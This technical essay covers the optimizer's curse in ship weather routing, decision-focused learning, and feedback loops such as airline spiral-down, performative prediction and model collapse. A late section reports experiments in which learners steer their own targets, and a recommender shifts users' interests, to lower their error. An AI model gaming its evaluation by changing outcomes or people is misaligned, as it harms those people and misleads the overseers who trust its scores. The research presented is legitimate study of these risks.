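Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options with equally spaced true values. Their first figures for the disappointment were too small, and they later corrected them (Smith and Winkler, 2007). If the options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not 0.22 as first published. In the shipping example, that means routes 5 tonnes apart and an average shortfall of 2.7 tonnes. If the options are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 98% of the time and the disappointment almost disappears.

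Real prediction errors are rarely independent. If the hull is dirtier than the fuel model assumes, the predictions for all ten routes are too low, and this shared error does not affect the choice of route. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the selection effect in the ten-route example halves to about 3.8 tonnes.

This is emergent behaviour as defined earlier. The fuel model passes a test for bias and the search program correctly finds the lowest prediction, so the estimates are consistently too low only when the two are used together. A test over all possible routes would miss the problem, but a shipping line can detect it by comparing predicted and actual fuel use on the routes it chose.

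*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) describes the same bias in programs that fit a decision to past data and then evaluate it on those data, and relates the bias to overfitting. Zalando's inventory optimiser probably has a version of this bias too. Simulating thousands of futures keeps random variation small, but it can't remove errors in the demand forecast that make one ordering policy look cheaper than it is.

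### From a weather forecast to a ship's course

Weather routing is the search for the best route between two ports, given a weather forecast and the ship's energy performance (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *State-of-the-art optimization algorithms in weather routing*). *Sensitivity of Ship Voyage Optimizations to Various Energy Cost Models* (Chen and Mao, 2024) describes a three-part stack for a chemical tanker: the weather data, a model of the ship and a search algorithm.

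The first errors come from the forecasts of wind, waves and currents. Forecast storms may be too smooth, as described above, or in the wrong place. Even a small error in the current matters, because the power a ship needs in calm water rises roughly with the cube of its speed through the water. Suppose a ship must make 12 knots over the ground and the forecast shows a following current of 1 knot. The program sets a speed of 11 knots through the water. If the current isn't there, the ship needs (12/11)³ ≈ 1.30 times the planned power to arrive on time.

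The ship model estimates fuel use from these conditions. Chen and Mao's physics-based version adds up the resistance from calm water, wind, waves, currents and shallow water. Multiplying the total resistance by speed and dividing by the efficiency of the hull, propeller and shaft gives engine power. Multiplying that power by the engine's fuel use per unit of energy gives the rate at which the ship burns fuel. A model trained on the ship's own measurements can replace one or more of these steps.

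*Comparative study of global pooling for pre-departure ship fuel consumption prediction* (Im, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately learned models predict fuel consumption using only inputs available before departure. Seven of the 19 earlier studies it reviewed had used measurements from the voyage, such as engine power, or earlier readings of fuel consumption. Across 21 ships, the best single model for the whole fleet had an average error of 8.92%, compared with 11.14% for separate models of each ship. For ships with no records of their own, the median error was 11.20%, and errors tended to be larger for ships that differed more from the rest of the fleet.

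These errors are larger than the savings the program is looking for. *BERS* (Precioso, Suárez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the International Maritime Organization expects weather routing to save 0–5%. A fuel model with a 9% error can still rank routes correctly if most of the error is common to all of them, but the average error doesn't show how much is common.

The search then combines the forecast and the ship model. Chen and Mao's program divides the sea into a grid of waypoints, each with a position and a time. It calculates the energy needed to travel every link between neighbouring waypoints at speeds from 0.5 to 1.2 times a reference speed. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, finds the chain of links with the lowest total energy.

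### Routes into unfamiliar seas

The search has to evaluate links in conditions that are absent from the ship's records. Chen and Mao warn that learned models may give unreasonable results in such conditions, whereas models based on physical formulas extrapolate better but can miss unusual conditions.

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly a learned model can perform in conditions its training data didn't cover. The researchers used about 3.88 million one-second records from a Canadian icebreaker. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached an R² of 0.99 when they split the records at random into training and test data. (An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.) With the random split, almost every test record had a near-identical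 record from seconds earlier or later in the training data. When they trained on the earliest 80% of records and tested on the rest, the random forest's R² fell to −0.36, while that of ridge regression, a simple linear model, rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

Decision trees of this kind predict averages of past cases, so they can't forecast fuel use beyond the range in their training data. In a separate set of later records, actual consumption ranged from about 230 to 1,150 litres an hour, but the random forest's predictions mostly stayed between 450 and 850. A baseline built on physical formulas beat every tuned tree model that used the same inputs, though not the linear models.

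Suppose a route search uses such a model for a ship whose crew has always avoided waves above 5 metres, so the records contain none. The ship burns 2 tonnes of fuel an hour in 5-metre waves and would burn 3 in 7-metre waves, but the tree model predicts 2 for both. On a direct route with 40 hours of 7-metre waves, the predicted fuel use is 80 tonnes and the true figure is 120. A detour takes 50 hours at 1.8 tonnes an hour, or 90 tonnes. The program chooses the direct route, and the ship burns 30 tonnes more than it would have on the detour.

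This error would never have appeared on the crew's usual routes. The search finds it because errors tend to be largest in unfamiliar conditions, and the program keeps the routes where these errors make fuel use look low.

Unusual speeds can cause the same problem. BERS, the routing program of Precioso and colleagues, chose average speeds between 8 and 9 knots for an 88-metre cargo ship, and about 90% of its route segments were between 5 and 12 knots. But its fastest segment was about 23 knots, so the ship model also has to be accurate far from the usual speed.

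### Re-routing at sea

Errors in the first plan matter less if the program searches again whenever a new forecast arrives, perhaps every 6 to 12 hours. The ship then sails only the first part of each plan, where the forecast is most reliable. But it can't undo the distance it has already sailed, and each new search again tends to pick routes that forecast errors make look better than they are.

Suppose the optimiser in the ten-route example searches again when the ship is halfway. The ship has burned 50 tonnes of fuel and will actually need 50 more on any of the ten remaining routes, but the predictions have errors of 2.5 tonnes. The lowest of the ten predictions averages 46.2 tonnes. The estimated total has risen from 92.3 to 96.2 tonnes, and it will reach 100 by the time the ship arrives. The crew may look for an engine fault, although the estimate rises only because the optimiser selected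 the lowest prediction, which tends to be too low.

### Predicted and actual savings

Most published savings come from simulations in which the program knows the weather in advance. Kisialiou and Halvorsen-Weare (2026), in *How much can energy-efficient voyage planning save?*, simulated 48 weekly crossings from New Orleans to Rotterdam for SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute. They compared each optimised voyage with one that arrived at the same time but sailed at constant speed along the great circle, the shortest path over the globe. The average saving was 14.22%, about half from varying the speed and half from choosing the route. In summer, the route choice added only 2–5%.

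Precioso and colleagues simulated 366 daily departures on an Atlantic and a Pacific crossing, using recorded 2024 weather from ERA5. Their program cut mean energy use by 23–59% relative to the great-circle route. The largest saving was for a ship with rigid sails, which gains more from a route with favourable winds. Without sails, mean energy use on the Pacific crossing fell by 22.6%, but the median departure saved only 12.9%, so a few stormy voyages account for much of the gain. On the great-circle route, the ship departing on 6 December spent 78 hours in waves above 7 metres, with a peak above 13 metres. Few captains would hold that course, so part of the saving would not occur in practice.

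Using known weather removes forecast errors, which are one source of the optimiser's curse. But each study appears to have used the same ship model to choose routes and to calculate their energy use, so errors in that model can still make the chosen routes look better than they are. Precioso and colleagues say they don't claim robustness to forecast errors. BERS also took part in RISE's *SWOPP 3 Workshop*, a Swedish benchmark of routing programs, in which all participants received the same performance data for a generic ship. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing search methods, but it doesn't test predicted savings at sea.

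*SWR-Viz* (2025) gives one indication of how much forecast errors can add to fuel use. For a voyage of about 470 miles, the calculated fuel use was 57.30 tonnes with waves from a reanalysis and 58.97 tonnes with forecast waves, or 2.9% more. One short voyage is not enough to estimate the usual increase, but an increase of 2.9% would cancel a large part of a 5% saving.

Figures from ships in service don't settle the question. SINTEF's *Saving several tonnes of fuel per day with sails* reports that the chemical tanker Bow Olympus burns five tonnes less fuel a day with sails and AI-enhanced weather routing combined. SINTEF doesn't separate the two effects or give an earlier prediction to compare with the total. Sofar Ocean, which sells a routing service, distinguishes "delivered" gains, which assume that the crew followed all its guidance, from "realized" gains, which count only the guidance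 that crews did follow. The distinction is sensible, but the company calculates both figures itself.

None of these sources compares predicted savings with savings measured independently at sea. Such savings are difficult to measure because a ship sails only one of its possible routes. Researchers could assign optimised and ordinary routes at random over many voyages, or to sister ships that leave together. The optimiser's curse is much easier to measure. A shipping line can compare the fuel predicted at departure with the fuel the ship burned, and correct for the model's usual bias on routes that nobody optimised.

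### Why a more accurate predictor can choose a worse route

A prediction error affects an optimiser's choice only if it changes which option ranks first. Suppose a ship actually needs 100 tonnes of fuel for route A and 104 for route B. One predictor gives 110 and 114, so it is wrong by 10 tonnes on each route but still ranks A first. A second predictor gives 103 for A and 102 for B. Its errors are only 3 and 2 tonnes, but the optimiser picks B and the ship burns 4 tonnes more than it would have on A.

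The usual accuracy scores can't reveal this, because they count errors that all routes share and errors on routes that nobody would take. *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2019) points out that reducing prediction error doesn't necessarily reduce the loss from a bad decision. This is another mismatch between upstream and downstream goals, but here the downstream program isn't trained, so it can't learn to compensate.

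### Training a predictor on the decisions it causes

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training the predictor to reduce the cost of the resulting decisions, an approach now known as decision-focused learning. For a shipping line, let $c$ list the true fuel cost of every link on the map and $\hat c$ the predicted costs. Let $w^*(c)$ be the best route for costs $c$, written as a list with 1 for each link it uses and 0 for the others. The loss is

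$$\ell_{\text{SPO}}(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

which is the true cost of the route chosen from the predictions minus the true cost of the best route. This difference is called regret. In the two-route example, the first predictor has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4.

Regret is hard to train on. A small change in the predictions usually leaves the chosen route unchanged, so the loss stays flat and gives training no slope to follow, and then it jumps when another route takes the lead. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derived a substitute without jumps, called SPO+. For a choice between two routes with a true cost difference $d$ and a predicted difference $\hat d$, it reduces to

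$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}} = \max\big(0,\; |d| - 2s\hat d\,\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if $d$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The loss is zero once the predicted difference has the right sign and at least half the true size. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, show that minimising SPO+ on enough data also gives low regret with high probability, under certain conditions.

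In experiments on shortest paths and investment portfolios, Elmachtoub and Grigas found significant improvements, particularly when the predictor was too simple for the real relationship. To see why, suppose a northern route burns 2 tonnes less fuel than a southern one when waves are below 4 metres, and 22 tonnes more when they are 4 metres or higher. The predictor has to be a straight line in wave height, and the four wave heights are equally common. The table compares the line with the lowest squared error and the flattest line with an SPO+ loss of zero.

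| Wave height | True extra fuel on northern route (tonnes) | Least-squares line | SPO+ line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −2 | −6.8 | −25 |
| 2 m | −2 | 0.4 | −13 |
| 3 m | −2 | 7.6 | −1 |
| 4 m | 22 | 14.8 | 11 |
| RMSE | | 6.6 | 13.9 |
| Average regret | | 1 | 0 |

With the least-squares line, the ship goes south in waves of 2 and 3 metres, which wastes 2 tonnes each time. The SPO+ line has twice the error but always leads to the right route. A more flexible predictor could fit all four points and would not need a special loss.

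But the SPO+ line is good only for this one decision. Suppose a new port charge makes the northern route more expensive by the equivalent of 10 tonnes of fuel, so that the southern route is always better. With the least-squares line, the ship now takes the right route every time. With the SPO+ line, it still goes north in waves of 1 and 2 metres and loses the equivalent of 8 tonnes each time, an average regret of 4 tonnes per voyage. Even without the charge, the SPO+ line would be a poor guide for buying fuel, since it predicts a saving of 25 tonnes where the true saving is 2.

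Decision-focused learning therefore ties a predictor to one optimiser, including its prices and constraints. This can suit a fuel model that only one routing program uses, but it would not suit ECMWF's forecasts, which shipping lines, flood forecasters and many others use to make different decisions. Training also takes more computing, because it involves solving the routing problem repeatedly.

### Shrinkage and robust optimisation

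Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction that leaves the predictor alone and adjusts its output. It moves each prediction towards what similar routes usually cost, a step called shrinkage. If the true costs of such routes have mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the prediction $\hat c$ has error variance $\sigma^2$, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat c - m).$$

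This is the formula from the single-temperature analysis, with the usual cost in place of the earlier forecast. In the example of ten identical routes, $\tau^2$ is zero, so every estimate becomes 100 tonnes and the disappointment disappears.

If all predictions have the same error variance and the same $m$ and $\tau^2$, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. Otherwise it can change the decision, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains. Say similar routes use 100 tonnes of fuel on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A stormy route is predicted to use 92 tonnes, with an error standard deviation of 10, and a calm one 94 tonnes, with an error standard deviation of 2. The corrected estimates are 98.4 and 94.8, so the program should choose the calm route. The method needs good values for $m$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, which a shipping line would have to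 estimate from past voyages.

The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing the best option in randomised experiments, finds that the best method for accurately estimating the value of the chosen option differs from the best method for keeping regret low. A shipping line needs an accurate estimate to decide how much fuel to load, while a routing program needs to keep regret low.

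Robust optimisation deals with errors in the search itself. Instead of one prediction per route, the program receives a set $U$ of plausible costs and picks the route whose worst case is best:

$$\min_{w}\; \max_{c \,\in\, U}\; c^\top w.$$

If the plausible range is two standard errors either way, the stormy route could use 112 tonnes and the calm one 98, so the program again chooses the calm route. But the worst case can be a poor guide. Suppose one route uses 90 tonnes in 19 cases out of 20 and 130 in the other, an average of 92. A program that compares only worst cases would reject it for a route that always uses 110. Under Zalando's less cautious rule, which selects the lowest 75th percentile of cost, the program would choose the route that usually uses 90. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) combines robust optimisation with decision-focused learning.

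Ensemble forecasts can supply the set of plausible costs, since each member gives a different cost for the same route. Zygarlowska, Dumard and Rochut (2025), in *Ensemble weather routing solutions towards safety and decarbonisation of maritime transport*, argue for using ensemble probabilities to plan voyages. However, an ensemble covers only the uncertainty in the weather. If every member has 7-metre waves on the direct route, the tree model in the earlier example still predicts 2 tonnes an hour for all of them, and the range of costs is misleadingly narrow.

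Shrinkage and robust optimisation help little when nobody knows how large the errors are, as in sea conditions the ship has never recorded. It is safer to limit the search in those cases, for example by banning routes through waves higher than any in the fuel model's training data. Precioso and colleagues used a softer rule, a penalty for waves above 7 metres. It worked on most departures, but four of the 366 Pacific routes with sails still exceeded the limit, one by more than 2 metres, because a soft penalty allows high waves if avoiding them would use too much energy.

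## When decisions change the data that the next forecast learns from

A ship that avoids high waves collects no fuel records in them. If its fuel model overestimates consumption in rough seas, the routing program keeps sending the ship elsewhere, so retraining never corrects the error. An underestimate is corrected sooner, because the program sends the ship into rough seas and the crew finds out how much fuel the ship actually burns there. This is a feedback loop between decisions and training data, and in the worst cases each retraining makes the decisions worse.

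### A carrier that shrinks while demand stays the same

Suppose demand for space on a container service is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 containers per sailing, but the carrier doesn't know this. Each month, after many sailings, it sets next month's capacity to the average number of containers it carried per sailing. It keeps no record of the bookings it turned away. Statisticians call such data censored, because a full ship shows only that demand was at least as high as capacity.

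With demand $D$ and capacity $c$, the average load is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(D,c)] = \int_0^c \frac{x}{100}\,dx + c\left(1-\frac{c}{100}\right) = c - \frac{c^2}{200}.$$

The integral covers the sailings with unused space, and the other term covers the full ones. A carrier that starts with a capacity of 50 containers per sailing cuts it to 37.5, then 30.5, then 25.8. After a year it offers about 11, and capacity tends to zero, the only value the rule leaves unchanged.

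Average demand stays at 50, and each forecast fits the data it came from. The usual indicators improve. The ships are 75% full in the first month, 81% in the second and 85% in the third, while the gap between the forecast and the average load falls from 12.5 containers to 7.0 and then 4.6. One warning sign is that the share of sailings that leave completely full rises from 50% to about 70%.

The shrinkage is emergent behaviour, since the forecaster calculates the average load correctly and the capacity rule would stay at 50 if its input were average demand. The carrier can therefore break the loop by recording every booking request, as long as it doesn't count customers twice when they try again for the next sailing. Without such records, it could occasionally run a sailing with space for 100 containers. Those sailings would show the full range of demand but leave some space empty.

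### Airline seats and the spiral-down effect

Airlines sell the same seats at different fares, and they reserve some of them for customers who will pay more. The number of reserved seats is the protection level. A standard method, Littlewood's rule from 1972, keeps reserving seats until one more would earn no more on average than selling it now at the low fare. With a high fare $f_1$, a low fare $f_2$ and high-fare demand $D_1$, the protection level $\ell$ satisfies

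$$f_1\, P(D_1 \ge \ell) = f_2.$$

If the low fare is 70% of the high one, the airline reserves as many seats as it has a 70% chance of filling with high-fare customers. The rule assumes that low-fare customers book first and that each customer wants only one of the two fares.

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses what happens when that last assumption is wrong. Many customers would pay the high fare but buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. When the airline offers more cheap seats, these customers take them and high-fare sales fall. The airline then lowers its estimate of high-fare demand, reserves fewer high-fare seats on the next flight and sells even more cheap ones.

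*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Eijken, 2009) gives an example with 60 seats, fares of 400 and 100, and exactly 50 flexible customers per flight. The airline starts with the best protection level and sets each later one to the 75th percentile of the high-fare demand observed so far, as Littlewood's rule requires for these fares.

| Flights | Protection level | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
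|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

Each flight has 10 more seats than customers, so high-fare sales are always 10 below the protection level. The level drops only when the latest, lower sales figure makes up three quarters of the record, so the total number of flights quadruples by the end of each stage. Cooper and colleagues proved that when demand is fixed and below capacity, and all customers are flexible, the protection level never rises and reaches zero after a finite number of flights.

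They also proved a result for random demand. Suppose observed high-fare demand follows a normal distribution whose mean equals the current protection level, with a known standard deviation $\sigma$, and the airline estimates the mean from all past flights. The expected change in the protection level after flight $k$ is then

$$\frac{\sigma z}{k},$$

where $z$ is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $1 - f_2/f_1$. If the low fare is more than half the high fare, $z$ is negative and the level falls without limit, which in practice means to zero. If the low fare is less than half, the level rises without limit. With a standard deviation of 10 seats and a low fare at 70% of the high one, the expected fall is about 27 seats over the first 100 flights and 39 over the first 1,000. An airline could easily mistake so slow a decline for a change in the market.

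An earlier conference paper by the same researchers (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004) has a more realistic simulation. A flight has 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who want only the low fare arrive first, then 50 flexible ones, then 50 who want only the high fare. The best protection level is 95, which earns about 96. The airline wrongly believes that there are 75 customers of each fixed type and no flexible ones, so Littlewood's rule gives a level of 70, which would still earn about 91. But when the airline updates its estimate from actual high-fare sales, the level falls to its worst possible value in all ten simulated runs, and revenue drops to about 70, less than the airline would have earned by keeping its original estimate.

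Kleywegt and colleagues say that some practitioners know about the effect. Their own evidence consists of theorems and simulations, which show how the loop works but not how much money airlines have lost to it.

### When recording lost demand is enough

Recording lost demand would not help the airline in Eijken's example, because all 50 customers get a seat and the records are complete. The error is treating high-fare sales as fixed when they depend on how many cheap seats the airline offers.

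If the flight had 70 flexible customers, recording the customers it turned away would change the outcome. With a protection level of 40, the airline sells 20 cheap seats and then 40 expensive ones, and turns 10 people away. The sales data record a high-fare demand of 40, so the airline leaves the level unchanged. If it also records the 10 lost customers, it observes a demand of 50 and raises the level, and keeps raising it on later flights until it sells every seat at the high fare.

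Recording lost demand works best when each customer wants only one fare. Eren and Maglaras (2010), in *A maximum entropy joint demand estimation and capacity control policy*, show that an airline can then manage even without a record of the customers it turned away. If it reserved 50 seats and sold them all, it should record the demand as "at least 50" instead of 50. Their method finds the most spread-out distribution of demand that agrees with all such records and uses it to set the next protection level. If the current level is too low, the flight sells out too often, which raises the estimated demand. They prove that the protection level converges to the best one. The estimated distribution also becomes correct below that level, but the airline never learns much about demand above it.

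A simpler method by van Ryzin and McGill uses no demand forecast. The airline raises the protection level whenever the reserved seats sell out and lowers it whenever they don't.

For flexible customers, the airline needs a model of how people switch between fares. Eijken simulated a common seat-allocation method extended to include this switching, and found that it reduced the spiral but didn't eliminate it. He also warns against choosing a method only because it prevents the spiral, since some methods that prevent it earn little revenue.

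### Predictions that change what they predict

The airline and the container carrier both have a model whose use alters the data that people later score it on. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this situation a general theory. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. In their theory, a model with parameters $\theta$ leads to a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ of its own once people start to use it. With $\ell(Z;\theta)$ for the loss on a data point $Z$, the model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

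$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

There are two ways for a model to be the best. A performatively stable model $\theta_{PS}$ has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A performatively optimal model $\theta_{PO}$ has the lowest performative risk of all, counting the effect that each candidate would have on the data:

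$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

Suppose a port publishes a predicted waiting time of $\theta$ hours. Ships slow down when the prediction is long, which reduces the average wait to $30 - \theta/2$ hours. They also arrive more evenly, which reduces the variance of the wait to $225 - 9\theta$, at least for predictions below 25 hours. The port retrains by setting each prediction to the average wait under the previous one. Starting from 16 hours, it predicts 22, then 19, then 20.5, and eventually settles at the stable point of 20, where the prediction equals the average wait it produces. The mean squared error there equals the variance, which is 45.

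The mean squared error is lowest when the port predicts 22 hours. The average wait is then 19 hours, so the prediction is 3 hours too long, but the variance falls to 27 and the mean squared error is 27 + 9 = 36. The port gets a lower error by publishing a figure that is wrong on average, because the longer prediction makes waiting times more regular.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes at no more than some rate $\beta$. It must also be strongly convex, so that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\gamma$. Finally, the data must not react too strongly to the model. If a change in the parameters shifts the distribution by at most $\varepsilon$ times the size of that change, retraining converges when

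$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1,$$

and each round reduces the distance to the stable point by at least this factor. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For a port that predicts an average, the practical limit is a response of one hour for each hour of prediction. If ships reacted so strongly that each extra hour of predicted waiting cut the average wait by 1.2 hours, the predictions would swing further with each retraining.

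The container carrier is a borderline case. At low capacities, its average load changes almost one for one with its forecast, so the theorem doesn't apply, but the forecast still converges slowly to zero. Zero is stable, and it is also optimal under the chosen loss function, because a carrier that expects no cargo and takes none has a perfect forecast. The loss function doesn't count the business the carrier loses.

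### What later work has added

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable models can be far from optimal ones. They also found conditions under which the performative risk is convex, so that a program can minimize it directly instead of retraining repeatedly. This requires information about how the data would change in response to models that nobody has used yet.

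It is hard to learn from old records how a prediction affects the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the prediction as one cause of the outcome, along with the usual inputs. If a port's program always predicts 20 hours in a given kind of weather, the port can't tell from its records how a prediction of 22 hours would have changed the outcome in that weather. To find out, it would have to vary its predictions on purpose or find past cases in which they varied for unrelated reasons.

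The original conditions also fit neural networks poorly, because their loss is rarely convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore lets the data distribution depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This makes sense because ships react to the published waiting time, not to the network's weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves faster convergence under weaker conditions than the 2023 paper, and shows that the analysis can't be tightened further within the same framework.

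Calibration, a common check on forecasts, is no protection either. When a calibrated forecaster predicts a 20-hour wait, the wait is 20 hours on average. But a forecaster can correctly describe bad outcomes that it helps to cause. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can pass even a demanding version of the calibration test while having the highest possible performative risk.

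### Whether training can find predictions that steer the outcome

A training program might find a figure like the port's 22-hour prediction by itself, depending on how the port tests candidate predictions. On old records from when the port published 20 hours, a prediction of 20 has a squared error of 45 and a prediction of 22 has 49, so the port keeps 20. In live trials where ships see each prediction, 22 has a squared error of 36 and 20 has 45, so the port chooses 22. Both tests use squared error, but only the live trials account for a prediction's effect on the ships.

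Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how the choice of training method can have this effect. They say a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. They call the incentive hidden if the training method doesn't lead the learner to that behaviour even with enough capacity and experience.

The first test is a prediction task with two random targets, both with a mean of zero, and no inputs. The intended answer is to predict zero for both. But if the prediction for the second target exceeds 0.5, the first target becomes exactly zero at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first target's variance from the expected error at the next step. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts each prediction to reduce only the current error, so it settles near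 zero and passes the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly varies the training settings. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets an easier first target, scores well and is copied. Although the loss was unchanged, learners in large populations often failed the test, and short intervals between replacements made failure more likely.

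In the second test, a program repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by one point. A program trained only on the current reward should always defect, and with ordinary training it did. Population-based training often led to cooperation instead. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, had no outer selection step but also led to cooperation in three of five runs. This is likely because a program that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the last round too, so cooperation is correlated in the records with the points that the previous move earned.

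The researchers' remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the task so that each learner's earlier actions benefit a different learner. It brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, except with small populations and very short intervals, where up to 20% of actions were still cooperative. It couldn't help the port, where each prediction affects the same waiting time later used to score it.

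A third experiment simulated a news site where a small network recommended articles to different types of user. Each recommendation increased the user's interest in the topic, and users who disliked the recommended articles visited less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the network's click predictions faster, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. By the end, the audience usually consisted of a single type of user. Context swapping didn't work in this experiment.

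Krueger and colleagues made steering possible in all three tasks, so the results can't show how common it is elsewhere. The news site's users would have changed under ordinary training too, so only the additional change under population-based training is evidence of steering. That additional change appeared only among learners with an accuracy above 60%. Below that level, population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did. The experiments do show that a team can introduce steering by changing how it selects models, without changing the loss.

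This can happen in a deployed forecasting program only if its predictions affect the outcomes used to score it and the selection method rewards it for that effect. Arrival forecasts could meet the first condition, since ports use them to reserve berths. A shipping line that trains its model only on old records doesn't meet the second, but a line that runs several models in live service and keeps the one with the lowest error might. Krueger and colleagues didn't test any program in commercial use, so their experiments don't show whether this has happened at a shipping line.

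### Weather models and model-made data

A forecast of a storm doesn't alter the storm, so a weather model can't lower its error by changing the weather. A program that predicts storm damage or shipping delays can lower its error by changing the outcome, because people act on its warnings. Weather forecasting has a different feedback loop, in which models produce part of the data that later models learn from.

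ERA5 already contains such data, since short forecasts go into every analysis. *Development of an offline and online hybrid model* (2024) attributes ERA5's remaining biases mainly to the physics model that supplied those forecasts. Some developers train on simulations alone. *ACE* (2023), a learned climate model, was trained on 100 simulated years from the atmospheric part of the US weather model, partly because reanalyses cover only a limited period of recent climate. ACE can inherit that model's errors, but there is no feedback loop, because none of ACE's output goes back into its training data.

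Text and image generators can degrade in a closed loop, where each generation of a model learns only from the output of the one before. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this effect, called model collapse, in *Nature*. Rare cases disappear first, and then the output becomes steadily more uniform. The effect occurs even with a normal distribution. Suppose a program fits a normal distribution to 20 data points by maximum likelihood, draws 20 new points from it, and repeats the process with the new points. Each round reduces the expected variance by 5%, so about 8% of it is left after 50 rounds. Other researchers have found that keeping the original data in the training set at every round can prevent the collapse.

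Weather models have an advantage here because new measurements enter every analysis. Suppose a model's short forecasts are too warm by $b_n$ degrees, and the analysis gives unbiased measurements a weight of $K$. The analysis is then too warm by $(1-K)\,b_n$. If the next model learns this bias and adds an error of $\delta$ of its own,

$$b_{n+1} = (1-K)\,b_n + \delta, \qquad \text{which settles at} \qquad \frac{\delta}{K}.$$

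If measurements have a weight of 1/5, as in the single-temperature example, and each generation adds a new error of 0.1 °C, the bias levels off at 0.5 °C. If measurements are scarce and their weight is only 1/50, it levels off at 5 °C. Without any measurements, it grows forever. By this reasoning, the danger is greatest in places with few instruments, such as over sea ice, and small where observations are plentiful.

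Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025), in *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, ran two rounds of such a loop. They combined SPEEDY, a simple physics model with a grid of about 300 kilometres, with a learned component. They treated ERA5 as the true weather and simulated measurements at 500 places by adding random errors to its values. They trained the first hybrid on analyses made with SPEEDY for 1981 to 2009, used it to make new analyses for the same years, and trained a second hybrid on those. For comparison, they trained another hybrid directly on ERA5.

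The table compares the errors of each hybrid's analyses for 2011 with those of SPEEDY's.

| Quantity | Trained on the truth | First hybrid | Second hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, upper level | 35.3% lower | 17.9% lower | 19.9% lower |
| Temperature, middle level | 22.7% lower | 2.8% lower | 1.5% lower |
| Temperature, lowest level | 46.3% lower | 2.4% higher | 13.5% higher |
| Humidity, lowest level | 48.5% lower | 0.1% lower | 8.3% higher |

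The loop helped slightly at the upper level, where the first hybrid was already much better than SPEEDY, but made results worse near the ground, where it was not much better. Elliott and colleagues trace the worst temperature errors to the way their hybrid handles the poles and to its difficulty in correcting forecasts over ice. Retraining amplified both problems. They suspect that their analysis method also contributed, because it didn't correct a large surface pressure error caused by SPEEDY's coarse representation of mountains. A better method might therefore make retraining more useful.

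The results were more favourable for forecasts one to three days ahead, where both hybrids from the loop had lower errors for most variables than the one trained on the truth. Part of this gain came from smoothing, which model collapse would also produce. But the forecasts didn't become steadily smoother from one round to the next. The error at which forecasts level off is a rough measure of how much they vary. For the north-south wind at the middle level, it was 10.5 metres per second for the hybrid trained on the truth, 9.6 for the first hybrid in the loop and 9.8 for the second. Two rounds with a coarse model are too few to rule out a slow collapse.

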